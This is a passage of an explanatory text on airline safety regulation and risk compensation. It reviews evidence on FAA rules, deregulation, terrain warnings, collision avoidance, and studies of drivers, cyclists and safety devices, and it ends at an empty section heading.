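Researchers could not use OSHA's inspection lotteries to measure the effect of inspections on deaths or disasters, because too few occurred in the sample. Fatal airline accidents are even rarer, but investigators examine every one and usually establish the cause. Researchers can then compare how often one type of crash, such as flying into a mountain, happened before and after a rule aimed at preventing it. They learn less from the overall accident rate, because the federal safety rules covered nearly every airline from the same date, leaving few others for comparison.

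### The record to 2025

American airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and two in 1999, when they flew six times as many miles. The counts in the table come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

| Year | Deaths | Fatal accidents | Miles flown (millions) | Fatal accidents per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 499 | 17 | 1,130 | 15.0 |
| 1970 | 146 | 8 | 2,685 | 3.0 |
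| 1980 | 1 | 1 | 2,924 | 0.3 |
| 1985 | 526 | 7 | 3,631 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 39 | 6 | 4,948 | 1.2 |
| 1996 | 380 | 5 | 5,873 | 0.9 |
| 1999 | 12 | 2 | 6,793 | 0.3 |

*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) uses five-year averages because the number of deaths varies so much from year to year. About 110 passengers a year died in both the early 1950s and the mid-1990s, although passengers travelled almost 35 times as far in total in the later period.

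The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted 71 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2000 and 23 between 2001 and 2017, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). The fatal accident rate fell by about 80 per cent, from 0.03 to 0.006 per 100,000 flight hours. The rate for all accidents fell by only 28 per cent, because the official definition of an accident includes many minor events. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 jet accidents worldwide for 2025. Ten of them were tail strikes, in which the back of the aircraft scrapes the runway, and none of those ten hurt anyone.

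The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* records no deaths on board major scheduled airlines in 2024. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. In November 2025, an engine came off a UPS cargo jet as it left Louisville, and the crash killed the three people aboard and 11 on the ground.

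IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board airliners worldwide in 2025, about twice the five-year average. Fatal accidents have still become less frequent, falling from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing counted only 67 deaths on board in 2025, partly because it left out an Air India crash that experts had not yet classified.

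The American record also has a break in 1997, when the FAA moved most commuter airlines into the same category as large airlines. Miles flown in the commuter category fell from 591 million in 1996 to 42 million in 1999, and accidents per 100 million miles rose from 1.9 to 31, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data*. The rate rose because the airlines with larger aircraft had left the category and the smallest operators remained, not because commuter flying had become that much more dangerous.

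### Why there is no comparison group

Congress created the FAA in 1958, just as airlines were buying their first jets. By Savage's figures, deaths per passenger mile fell by 4 per cent a year in the 1950s and 14 per cent in the 1960s. Savage links the improvement to jets and better air traffic control.

New aircraft can greatly reduce the accident rate. The Boeing 727, a jet from the 1960s, has had 0.72 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million flights, compared with about 0.08 for the 737 models introduced in the late 1990s. Some of that difference comes from safer airports and better training in the later period. Technology and regulation are also not fully separate causes, because the FAA certifies every aircraft design and runs air traffic control.

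Other countries don't provide a good comparison, because their airlines buy the same aircraft and follow many of the same international standards. Crashes are also rare, which makes the effect of a rule hard to detect. American airlines had about four fatal accidents a year between 1983 and 2000. At that rate, a new rule would have to cut fatal accidents by about 40 per cent for the difference between the ten years before it and the ten years after to be distinguishable from chance.

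### Ending price and entry controls

In 1978 Congress began to end federal control over air fares and over which airlines could fly which routes. Critics feared that price competition would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training, and economists checked whether accidents rose.

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, fitted a trend to accidents per flight from 1955 to 1977 and found that later rates stayed close to it, though the rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no break in deaths per passenger mile either. Savage repeated both tests with data up to 1996 and found the same results.

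Savage then extended the 1960–78 trend forward, with less reassuring results. Accidents per flight levelled off around 1980 and by 1996 were far above the trend. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling with the trend until five very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. As with road deaths, the starting year matters. Accidents per flight fell by only 0.4 per cent a year in the 1950s, but by 5.6 per cent a year in the 1960s and 8.2 per cent in the 1970s, so a trend that starts in 1955 predicts slower progress than one that starts in 1960. Savage doubts that competition caused the levelling off and points out that airlines in 1996 still relied on the jets and air traffic control technology of 1980.

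The causes of accidents are more informative than the totals. If airlines had cut maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a larger share of accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, whose work Rose reviews, found that they caused a smaller share. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents per flight at the established airlines fell by 54 per cent, and those that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 per cent.

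New and struggling airlines give more cause for concern. Up to 1986, passengers on 19 jet airlines that had entered the market after 1978 faced a one in 870,000 risk of dying on each flight, compared with one in 11.8 million at established airlines. But the figure for new airlines is based on only three crashes. Rose also found that a profit margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 5 per cent fewer accidents the next year and over 15 per cent fewer fatal ones, mainly among small and medium-sized airlines. In a survey that Savage analysed with Leon Moses, pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely to say that their training had been inadequate and that maintenance had got worse.

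These studies test the effect of competition on safety, not the effect of the safety rules, because the FAA's requirements for pilots, maintenance and aircraft stayed in force. Airlines may have remained safe after 1978 because those rules stopped them from neglecting safety, or because the expense of a crash would have made them careful anyway. The accident record is consistent with both explanations.

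Enforcement weakened for a few years. The number of large airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985 while the FAA cut its staff until 1984, so inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The agency admitted that routine inspections "were mostly left undone". Accidents did not rise, which suggests that fewer inspections do little harm in the short run. Harm could still appear later, because an airline that trained its pilots well and bought good aircraft benefits for years after it stops spending on them. Savage thinks luck also kept accidents from rising.

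Airline deregulation probably affected safety most on the roads. *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities* (Bylow and Savage, 1991) estimates that it cut fares by 8.6 per cent and prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year because some people flew instead of driving. Savage puts the extra deaths in the air at 9 to 12 a year. The road estimate is rough because it rests on 24 yearly figures and closely correlated variables. An earlier study had put the number at 1,700, which Rose thought implausibly high.

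The same effect works in reverse when a safety rule makes flying more expensive. If lower fares accounted for all of Bylow and Savage's estimate, a 1 per cent rise in fares would cause roughly 20 to 35 road deaths a year. A costly rule that prevented one small airline crash every few years could therefore increase total deaths.

### The commuter rules of 1978

Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, were at least six times as dangerous as large airlines in the late 1970s. In 1978 the FAA imposed stricter requirements on them for pilot qualifications, crew training and maintenance, and for the first time set a minimum list of equipment.

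Rose reports that passenger deaths per boarding on commuter airlines fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85. Most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, the causes that the new rules addressed. Rose concludes that the rules seem to have had a dramatic effect.

Savage attributes most of the improvement to the change in aircraft. As traffic grew, commuter airlines replaced small piston-engined aircraft with larger turboprops, which have more reliable engines. Piston aircraft fell from 74 per cent of the fleet in 1978 to 26 per cent in 1994.

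The timing suggests that the change of aircraft cannot explain most of the early improvement. If airlines replaced piston aircraft at a steady pace, they still made up about 62 per cent of the fleet in 1982, the middle of the 1979–85 period. Even if piston aircraft had caused every death in 1978, a fall in their share from 74 to 62 per cent would have reduced the death rate by only about 16 per cent. This estimate is rough because larger aircraft carry more passengers each and airlines may have bought them fastest in the first few years. But the effect would have to be three times as large to explain a fall of more than half.

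Partnerships with large airlines could also have improved commuter safety. The commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny (later USAir) had as good a safety record in 1970–80 as the jet airlines, while the rest of the commuter industry did much worse. Most of that period was before the new federal rules. Large airlines may have imposed similar requirements on their partners, and such partnerships became more common in the 1980s. The rules probably caused a good part of the early improvement, but the later improvement came more from new aircraft.

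### Fines and lawsuits

The FAA fines airlines for breaking its rules, but the fines are small. Funari (2011), in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, found that those on passenger airlines between 1990 and 2006 averaged about $25,000, and that most were under $10,000. Funari then tested whether airlines became safer after a fine or after lawsuits by injured passengers and their families. In outline, the equation for 98 airlines was:

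injuries this quarter = airline effect + airline's own trend + effect of the date + effects of lawsuits and fines in each of the past four quarters

Fines had no detectable effect on injuries or on the number of accidents and smaller incidents. The estimates mostly pointed towards more injuries after a fine, probably because the FAA fines airlines that already have problems. Lawsuits did not reduce accidents or incidents either, but ten more lawsuits in a quarter were followed by about one fewer injury in the next.

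The lawsuit result may come from the method. The equation compares each quarter with the airline's own average, which includes the crash that led to the lawsuits. Suppose an airline has 27 quarters of data, the average in the study. One crash causes 54 injuries, there are no others, and 40 lawsuits follow in the next quarter. The airline averages two injuries a quarter, so the quarter with the lawsuits looks better than average even if the lawsuits had no effect. A simple version of the equation would yield an estimate of about half an injury prevented for every ten lawsuits. Funari's estimates ranged from half an injury to one, so this bias could explain much of the effect.

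The study also provides little evidence about the FAA's strongest sanction, taking away an airline's permission to fly. Six of the 98 airlines went out of business after losing that permission, three of them in 1996, the year a ValuJet crash drew attention to new airlines. If those airlines were dangerous, grounding them prevented injuries, but the study can't measure this because closed airlines drop out of its data.

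### Warning pilots about the ground

Studies of a single type of accident avoid some of these problems, because a device that warns of high ground can prevent only crashes into high ground. Investigators use the term "controlled flight into terrain" for accidents in which the crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. According to AOPA, the American private pilots' association, the crash was the latest in a long series of similar ones. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system, which measures height above the ground with a radar altimeter and sounds an alarm if the aircraft gets too low.

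Some airlines had already begun installing the system voluntarily. Before investigators had published their report on the TWA crash, the FAA ordered all airlines to install it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. At the same time, the FAA ordered clearer procedures for pilots and controllers during this kind of approach.

Fatal terrain crashes of large passenger aircraft fell from about 3.5 a year before terrain warning systems were introduced to 2 a year afterwards, according to the National Business Aviation Association's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*. No large passenger jet had a fatal terrain crash in US airspace between the 1974 order requiring the systems and 2006.

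The original system detected only the ground below the aircraft, so it gave little warning of steeply rising ground. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet fitted with it flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. American investigators recommended that the FAA study an enhanced version, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the world's terrain. According to SKYbrary's *TAWS* (2006), government researchers then found that the enhanced version could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents they analysed. This was a best case, because it assumed that crews would respond correctly.

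The FAA (2000) required the enhanced system on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats and gave operators until March 2005 to install it. The FAA had already approved some installations. Potter (2006), an FAA official, called the system "a stunning success" in *SE001*, a report to a joint government and industry safety group, and found that no US-registered aircraft fitted with it had crashed in this way.

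Other improvements can't easily explain 32 years without a fatal terrain crash in US airspace. Suppose there had been one a year before 1974, and that without the system the rate would have fallen by 8 per cent a year, as it did for all fatal airline accidents in the 1970s. About 11 crashes would then have been expected by 2006, and the chance of having none would have been about one in 40,000. If there had been only one every five years before 1974, the chance would have been about one in eight, so the strength of the evidence depends on how common these crashes were in the United States before the order.

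The order itself prevented fewer crashes than the device did. Suppose half the aircraft already had the device in 1974 and the other half would have got it gradually over the next six years without any order. Assuming one crash a year, the order prevented between one and two crashes, while the device prevented about 11. Nobody knows how fast the remaining airlines would have installed it, but early adoption by others suggests that many would have.

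### Collisions in the air

From 1956 to 1986, seven collisions between an airliner and another aircraft over the United States each killed at least 50 people. The last two, both involving small private aircraft, killed 144 people over San Diego in 1978 and 82 over the Los Angeles suburb of Cerritos in 1986. In December 1987 Congress ordered airliners with more than 30 seats to carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). The final deadline was the end of 1993.

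TCAS sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies, which include altitude, to calculate whether a collision is likely. If one is, it first alerts the crew and then instructs them to climb or descend. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so it became more useful when the FAA required small aircraft to carry altitude-reporting transponders in busy areas.

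No American airliner was lost in a midair collision during the next 31 years, from 1994 to 2024. This is strong evidence, but weaker than the evidence for terrain warnings, because collisions had already become rarer as radar coverage improved. Two of the large collisions happened between 1972 and 1986. At that rate, about four would have happened in the later period, and the chance of having none would be about one in 60. If better air traffic control would have halved the rate anyway, the chance rises to about one in eight.

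The law probably mattered more for TCAS than the 1974 order did for ground-proximity warnings, because airlines had done little more than test TCAS before the law. An airline that installs TCAS also protects the people in the other aircraft but pays the full cost, so it has less reason to buy TCAS than a system that protects only its own passengers. TCAS also causes a few injuries. Boeing lists two accidents in 2025 in which one person was seriously hurt when an airliner manoeuvred in response to a TCAS instruction.

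The airliner's TCAS worked as designed in the Washington collision, but it does not tell crews to climb or descend when they are close to the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames failures by both the FAA and the Army. The FAA had let helicopters fly directly beneath a path that airliners used to land, and had not acted on data showing repeated close encounters or on warnings from local controllers.

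Human factors also contributed, the NTSB's chairwoman told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although there were enough staff to split the work. The helicopter crew said they could see the jet and took responsibility for avoiding it. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but a transmission from the helicopter blocked most of the instruction.

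The NTSB issued 50 recommendations. It found that a newer system, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB can't make anyone adopt its recommendations, so requiring the system would take a rule or a law. In December 2026, almost two years after the crash, leaders in Congress agreed on a bill that would require aircraft to carry the equipment by 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The bill would also stop military aircraft from making routine flights without broadcasting their position (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). If Congress passes it, the deadline will fall about six to seven years after the crash, a much longer wait than the one after the TWA crash.

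The near-elimination of terrain crashes and of mid-air collisions are two of aviation's greatest successes, so they are not typical. Choosing types of accident because they almost disappeared is selection bias, and it will make investigations and mandates look more effective than they usually are. A fair test would follow every NTSB recommendation, including those the FAA rejected and those that did not work.

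### Reports, insurers, manufacturers and fear

The TWA crash also led to a system for reporting near misses. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. After the crash, the FAA ordered a national reporting system, which led to the confidential one NASA runs.

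Nobody has measured how many crashes the reporting system prevents. The number of reports doesn't show this, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots trust the system more. The system also depends on someone acting on the reports, which did not happen in Washington. The FAA treats airlines more leniently when they report their own violations, which may explain some of the small fines in Funari's data. Of the FAA's enforcement cases between 1993 and 2003, 53 per cent ended in a warning or a letter of correction and only 23 per cent in a legal penalty. The FAA may have to accept small fines in order to learn about hazards early.

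Airlines pay more for insurance after a crash, but most of the cost of the crash is spread out. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, in a study Rose reviews, estimated that an airline whose pilots caused a fatal crash paid about $10 million more for insurance over the next five years, in 1990 dollars. This increase accounts for a third to a half of the fall in the airline's share value, which was 1.6 per cent on the first day.

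Manufacturers have a similar incentive, and the FAA makes it stronger. In 1979 an engine came off a DC-10 on take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. The maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 per cent of its share value in four days, and another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed in 1989 and the FAA did not ground the model, McDonnell Douglas shares moved with the market. Investors may therefore have feared the regulator's response more than passengers' reactions.

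Passengers avoid an aircraft model after a crash, but not for long. In the two weeks after the 1989 crash, one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 on the routes studied chose another aircraft. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10 per cent of normal. Rose points out that reputation may still matter, because passengers who already expect an occasional crash have little reason to change their minds when one happens. A strong reputation effect could also keep airlines so careful that researchers rarely observe it.

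Fear of crashes also affects safety through politics. Between October 1988 and September 1989, the *New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets and seven about cancer, which killed far more people. Rose suggests that this preoccupation may be the ultimate reason airlines are so safe. But the same public alarm led Congress to create the FAA after the Grand Canyon collision and to require TCAS after Cerritos. Because fear is partly a cause of the rules, its effect on safety can't be fully separated from theirs.

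## Tests of whether people take more risk when protected

A driver with better brakes can start following the car in front more closely the same day, but a pilot with a terrain warning system has little scope to take more risk, because procedures and controllers fix the aircraft's route and height. The offset share depends on how much extra risk people take when protected. Economists and psychologists have two main theories about this behaviour, and researchers have tested them on taxi drivers, cyclists, go-kart drivers and ordinary motorists.

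### Two theories

In the economic theory, people trade safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner. Protection makes a crash less costly, so risky driving becomes cheaper and people do more of it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out a driver's choice roughly like this:

expected benefit = income + value of speed − price of the device − (probability of a crash × cost of a crash)

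Driving faster makes a crash more likely and more harmful, while an airbag reduces the harm. In theory, drivers pick the speed that gives them the largest expected benefit. Depending on their tastes, they may keep all the added safety, give up some or all of it for speed, or even end up in more danger than before, so theory alone can't predict the size of the offset.

A worked example shows how much depends on what else a crash costs. Suppose a driver cares only about time and about being killed, and the risk of death per mile rises with the fourth power of speed. The best speed minimises

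time cost ÷ speed + death cost × speed⁴

In this theory, a device that makes crashes 40 per cent less deadly raises a driver's best speed by about 11 per cent. The driver's risk of death falls by 10 per cent, so the offset share, the part of the benefit lost to faster driving, is about 0.76. If pedestrians' risk also rises with the fourth power of speed, it goes up by half. But if half the expected loss from a crash is something the device cannot prevent, such as a wrecked car or a lost licence, the best speed rises by less than 5 per cent, the driver's risk of death falls by 28 per cent, and the offset share is 0.29. Better brakes reduce the whole expected loss because they help to avoid the crash, so the theory predicts that drivers respond more to better brakes than to seat belts.

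Real drivers are probably less calculating than the theory of risk compensation assumes. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1.42 a.m. rather than 1.45.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, called risk homeostasis, in which people compare the risk they feel with a target level and adjust their behaviour until the two match, much as a thermostat controls temperature. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) explains that the target applies to accidents per hour on the road, not per mile. Under this theory, a safety device that does not change the target has no lasting effect, and the offset share is 1. Only measures that change how much risk people want, such as rewards for drivers who have not crashed, would work.

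Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that accidents fell sharply while drivers felt unsafe, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. But the economic theory also predicts that people take more care when the road seems more dangerous, so Sweden's experience does not favour either theory.

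The long-run record of road deaths counts heavily against Wilde's theory. The US road death rate per mile was about 20 times as high in 1921 as in 2024. Deaths per hour of driving could have stayed the same only if average speeds had risen twentyfold. Evans argues that no reasonable conversion from deaths to crashes could remove differences of this kind. Wilde's supporters can reply that the target level of risk has fallen, but then no accident record could contradict the theory. Hoyes argues in *Risk homeostasis theory* that accident statistics cannot show whether people have a target at all, which is one reason some researchers have turned to simulators.

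### How to measure the offset

Evans compares what a measure achieved with what engineers expected if nobody changed their behaviour. In the terms of the net-effect formula:

offset share = 1 − (actual cut in harm ÷ expected cut in harm)

The result is usually between 0 and 1, but it is above 1 if a safety measure increases harm and below 0 if people become more careful when protected.

The offset share is accurate only if the expected figure is. If engineers expect a device to cut injuries by 20 per cent but it can only cut them by 10 per cent, the calculation will give an offset share of 0.5 even if nobody drives differently. Who buys the device can also affect the result. Hoy (2023) points out that either safer or riskier drivers might adopt it first, so researchers must separate who buys a device from how buyers behave afterwards.

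Measuring speed or following distance directly does not require an expected figure, but it does not show how many more people get hurt. Maheshri and Winston also object that people in controlled tests face no real danger, and that drivers may behave differently when they know they are being filmed. The best design randomly assigns safety equipment to people driving in ordinary traffic, but researchers have rarely managed this.

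### Brakes, tyres and cruise control

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the best-known randomised trial, which took place in Munich in the 1980s. To test Wilde's theory, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. An earlier analysis of German crashes had suggested that these brakes could prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe ones.

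The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more near-collisions. Judged by the number of accidents, this riskier driving fully offset the benefit of the brakes. But the accidents that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented, so Evans concludes that the brakes probably reduced harm, though by less than expected.

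Random allocation prevented keen drivers from skewing the result by choosing the better cars. The study could still have missed a small benefit. Researchers would need about 900 accidents in each group to be fairly sure of detecting a 12.5 per cent cut, and that is a lot for part of one city's taxi fleet.

For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis in Oslo on the road to the airport. Drivers with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for other drivers. At 80 kilometres an hour, that is about 13 metres closer. The brakes were not assigned at random, so drivers who liked to follow closely may have been more likely to drive cars with anti-lock brakes.

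In an experiment on private roads, Evans and a colleague asked people to pull out across the path of an approaching car, using cars with either strong or weak acceleration. The stronger car could cross 0.50 seconds faster, but drivers accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the time saved. In Sweden, drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but still had a larger margin before they would skid.

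Crash records also suggest that drivers gave up some of the safety benefit of anti-lock brakes by taking more risk. Studies that Vrolix reviews found that American cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 per cent less likely than others to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. Rear impacts could have risen without any change in driving, because a following car without anti-lock brakes cannot stop as quickly. On dry roads, however, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 per cent more likely to run into a moving car ahead, which suggests that their drivers were going faster or following more closely. The margin of error is wide, from 8 to 38 per cent.

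According to NHTSA's summary of the crash studies, extra single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled the safety advantage of anti-lock brakes. Some of those crashes probably came from misuse. If a driver brakes hard and jerks the wheel, a car with locked wheels slides straight on, but a car with anti-lock brakes turns and may leave the road. TRL, a British transport laboratory, found that women with anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women without them, except among those who knew most about how the brakes worked. That exception fits misuse better than risk compensation, which should, if anything, grow as drivers learn more about their protection.

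Vrolix also describes a later American study in which only rollovers still showed a statistically significant increase. This is consistent with drivers having learned to use the brakes, but the study also included cars whose owners had chosen the brakes as an option, so its drivers may have been different.

Drivers can also respond to driving aids by paying less attention. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In one simulator study, four of twelve drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. On a test track, 18 drivers watched for the brake lights of the car ahead and reacted in time about a third less often when using the system. Both samples were small, and the tests covered only moments when the system did not help, so they do not show its overall effect on crashes.

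### Belts and airbags

Experiments with seat belts have produced conflicting results. In one, people drove a go-kart faster when they put on a belt after driving without one. Geller, who ran the experiment with a colleague, describes a Dutch follow-up in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* Drivers who normally refused to wear belts agreed to buckle up on real roads. They then drove faster, followed more closely and braked later. In a longer study, new wearers continued to drive faster and follow more closely.

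Evans cites a test-track study in which drivers kept the same speed with and without a belt, and road studies that found no change among drivers required by law to wear one. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, observers found no change in speed or following distance compared with Nova Scotia. The Dutch result may apply mainly to committed non-wearers, an unusual group, and the participants may have guessed what the experimenter was looking for.

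Evans used all the evidence on seat belts up to 1991 to estimate the offset share, the fraction of the expected benefit lost to riskier driving, at between −0.2 and 0.1. The share could be negative because fastening a belt may remind people that they could crash, and so make them drive more carefully. British casualty data are consistent with a larger offset, of up to about a third of the expected benefit to car occupants, but they do not show that the offset was larger than Evans estimated.

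Winston and colleagues used more detailed data to test airbags and anti-lock brakes. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, during which 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with anti-lock brakes. They estimated who bought each device and what happened to the buyers in a single statistical model, using insurance discounts and previous ownership to separate the effect of the equipment from the caution of the buyers. Safety-conscious people were more likely to buy both devices, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on accidents or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had used the added safety to travel faster.

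The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, too few to support so firm a conclusion. The best estimate is that airbags cut such accidents by about 20 per cent, but the standard error was 25 points, so the true effect could be anything from a cut of about 70 per cent to a rise of about 30 per cent. Winston and colleagues compare this estimate with an expected cut of 40 per cent, which gives an offset share of 0.5, with a margin of error from −0.7 to 1.7. They also report that NHTSA's early estimates were 40 per cent for deaths and 20 per cent for injuries. Since most accidents with an evident injury or worse are not fatal, 20 per cent is the fairer comparison, and it gives an offset share of zero.

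Insurance claims seemed to show a clearer response to airbags. For 16 of 21 car models, injury claims rose relative to other models in the year the maker added a driver's airbag. Later researchers questioned this because the data included rental cars. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) cites another study that attributed the harm to the kind of driver who chose an airbag and found no sign of a change in driving.

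### Bicycle helmets and medicine caps

Opponents of compulsory bicycle helmets often argue that helmets make cyclists reckless. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, gathered all the studies they could find on the question. Of the 23 studies, 18 did not support the argument, three had mixed results and two supported it. The two supporting studies came from the same British laboratory. One found that car drivers passed closer to a cyclist wearing a helmet, which is a change in the drivers' behaviour, not the cyclist's. The other measured risk-taking by having people inflate a balloon on a computer screen, not by observing them cycling.

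Most of the 23 studies are weak tests of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eight relied on what people said about themselves and eight on crash records. Ten of the 23 found that helmet wearers behaved more safely than others, but that could be because careful people are more likely to wear helmets. Only three studies measured the same cyclists first without a helmet and then with one, and none of the three supported the claim that people take more risks with a helmet.

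One of the three studies did find that cyclists who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, but it found no difference in cyclists who were not used to helmets, who are the people a law would affect. Esmaeilikia and colleagues do not count the slower riding as risk compensation, because it does not show that people speed up when they start wearing a helmet. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, complain that other researchers cite helmet research uncritically as proof that people do. The objection is fair for a law that makes new people wear helmets, but the economic theory predicts that people respond to losing protection as well as gaining it, so the slower riding is some evidence for the theory.

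Vertlib and colleagues list other studies with less reassuring results, including one in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. Overall, the evidence suggests any increase in risk-taking is small.

In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi described a "lulling effect", in which safer packaging, such as child-resistant medicine caps, makes parents less careful. Winston and colleagues give the example of people who leave the cap off because it is hard to open. In the net-effect formula, this is strictly a loss of uptake rather than extra risk-taking. A parent who closes the cap but stops locking the medicine cupboard is a clearer case of offsetting. In both cases, the child bears the risk of a choice that saves the adult a little trouble.

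### When people respond

James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher whose work is summarised in Masliah's *Risk Compensation* (2018), suggested that people are unlikely to respond to a safety measure by taking more risk if they do not notice it, if it does not affect them, if they have no reason to change their behaviour, or if somebody controls what they do. The pilots in the example at the start of this section meet the last condition, since they have far less freedom than drivers.

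In the firmest result on this subject, Evans found no case in which road users measurably responded to a change they could not see, such as stronger beams inside car doors.

People also respond more to equipment that helps them control a vehicle than to equipment that protects them in a crash. A driver feels better brakes at every junction, but a belt helps only in a crash, which most people hardly ever experience. At the 2024 American death rate, driving 10,000 miles a year carries a roughly one in 8,000 risk of a death. Few people would notice if a device cut that risk by 40 per cent. Evans argues that a likely $20 fine affects how fast people drive more than a remote chance of being killed does.

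How people respond to protection also depends on what they gain by taking risks. Racing drivers earn a great deal by going slightly faster, and drivers in the Indianapolis 500 have died at about 1,400 times the rate per mile of ordinary motorists. One would therefore expect extra risk-taking to cancel more of the benefit of protection in racing than elsewhere, but racing is a poor guide to how people drive to work. On ordinary roads, holders of American sports-car racing licences also crashed more than similar drivers. Their extra skill may have tempted them to drive faster, or people who already liked driving fast may have been more likely to apply for a licence.

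### Cases that do not fit

Road lighting meets all the conditions for a large offset. Drivers notice it, it helps them avoid crashes, and it lets them go faster. The studies that Vrolix cites found that lighting a previously dark road cut fatal night accidents by 64 per cent on average. Even if lighting could have prevented all fatal night accidents, the offset share would be at most 0.36. The real benefit may be smaller, since authorities tend to light roads after unusually many accidents, and 19 per cent of the estimates showed accidents rising. But lighting clearly did not produce the complete offset inferred from the number of accidents in Munich.

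Maheshri, Winston and a colleague found that automatic emergency braking and similar systems cut accidents by 11 to 14 per cent, a figure that includes the effect of any change in driving. Vertlib and colleagues compared 6,318 car models in Israel and found 11 to 14 per cent more speeding tickets for models that warn drivers about drifting out of lane, getting too close to the car ahead or approaching a pedestrian. The increase appeared only among models whose drivers also collected many parking tickets, so a minority of drivers may account for most of the extra speeding, while the rest become safer. However, the study could not follow individual drivers, and people who like to speed may have chosen the models with these warnings.

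Pedestrians seem to take too much extra risk at painted crossings. A five-year American study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings found that cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the marked ones, relative to the number who crossed. Paint doesn't physically protect anyone, so any expected benefit depended on drivers taking more care. Evans thinks pedestrians trusted the paint but drivers ignored it. The study compared different crossings rather than the same ones before and after painting, so some of the gap may come from officials marking the more dangerous places.

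The evidence on car size is also puzzling. A heavier car protects people in a crash but does not make a crash easier to avoid, so drivers should change their behaviour only slightly. Evans found that people in collisions between two small cars were 2.35 times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as people in collisions between two large cars. But small cars had 30 per cent fewer such casualties for each car registered, which implies that they had 70 per cent fewer of these collisions (0.70 ÷ 2.35 = 0.30). Caution alone cannot explain so large a difference. Small cars probably also cover fewer miles and do more of their driving in towns, where speeds are lower.

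Protected people are sometimes more cautious. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who worked towards a safe-driving target. Those who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it kept further away from others than people without masks did. Garza and colleagues believe that having a choice made people behave more safely in other ways too. The comparison between drivers who had chosen their target and those who had not gives this some support, but the mask result does not, because cautious people were probably more likely to wear masks.

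### Harm to other people

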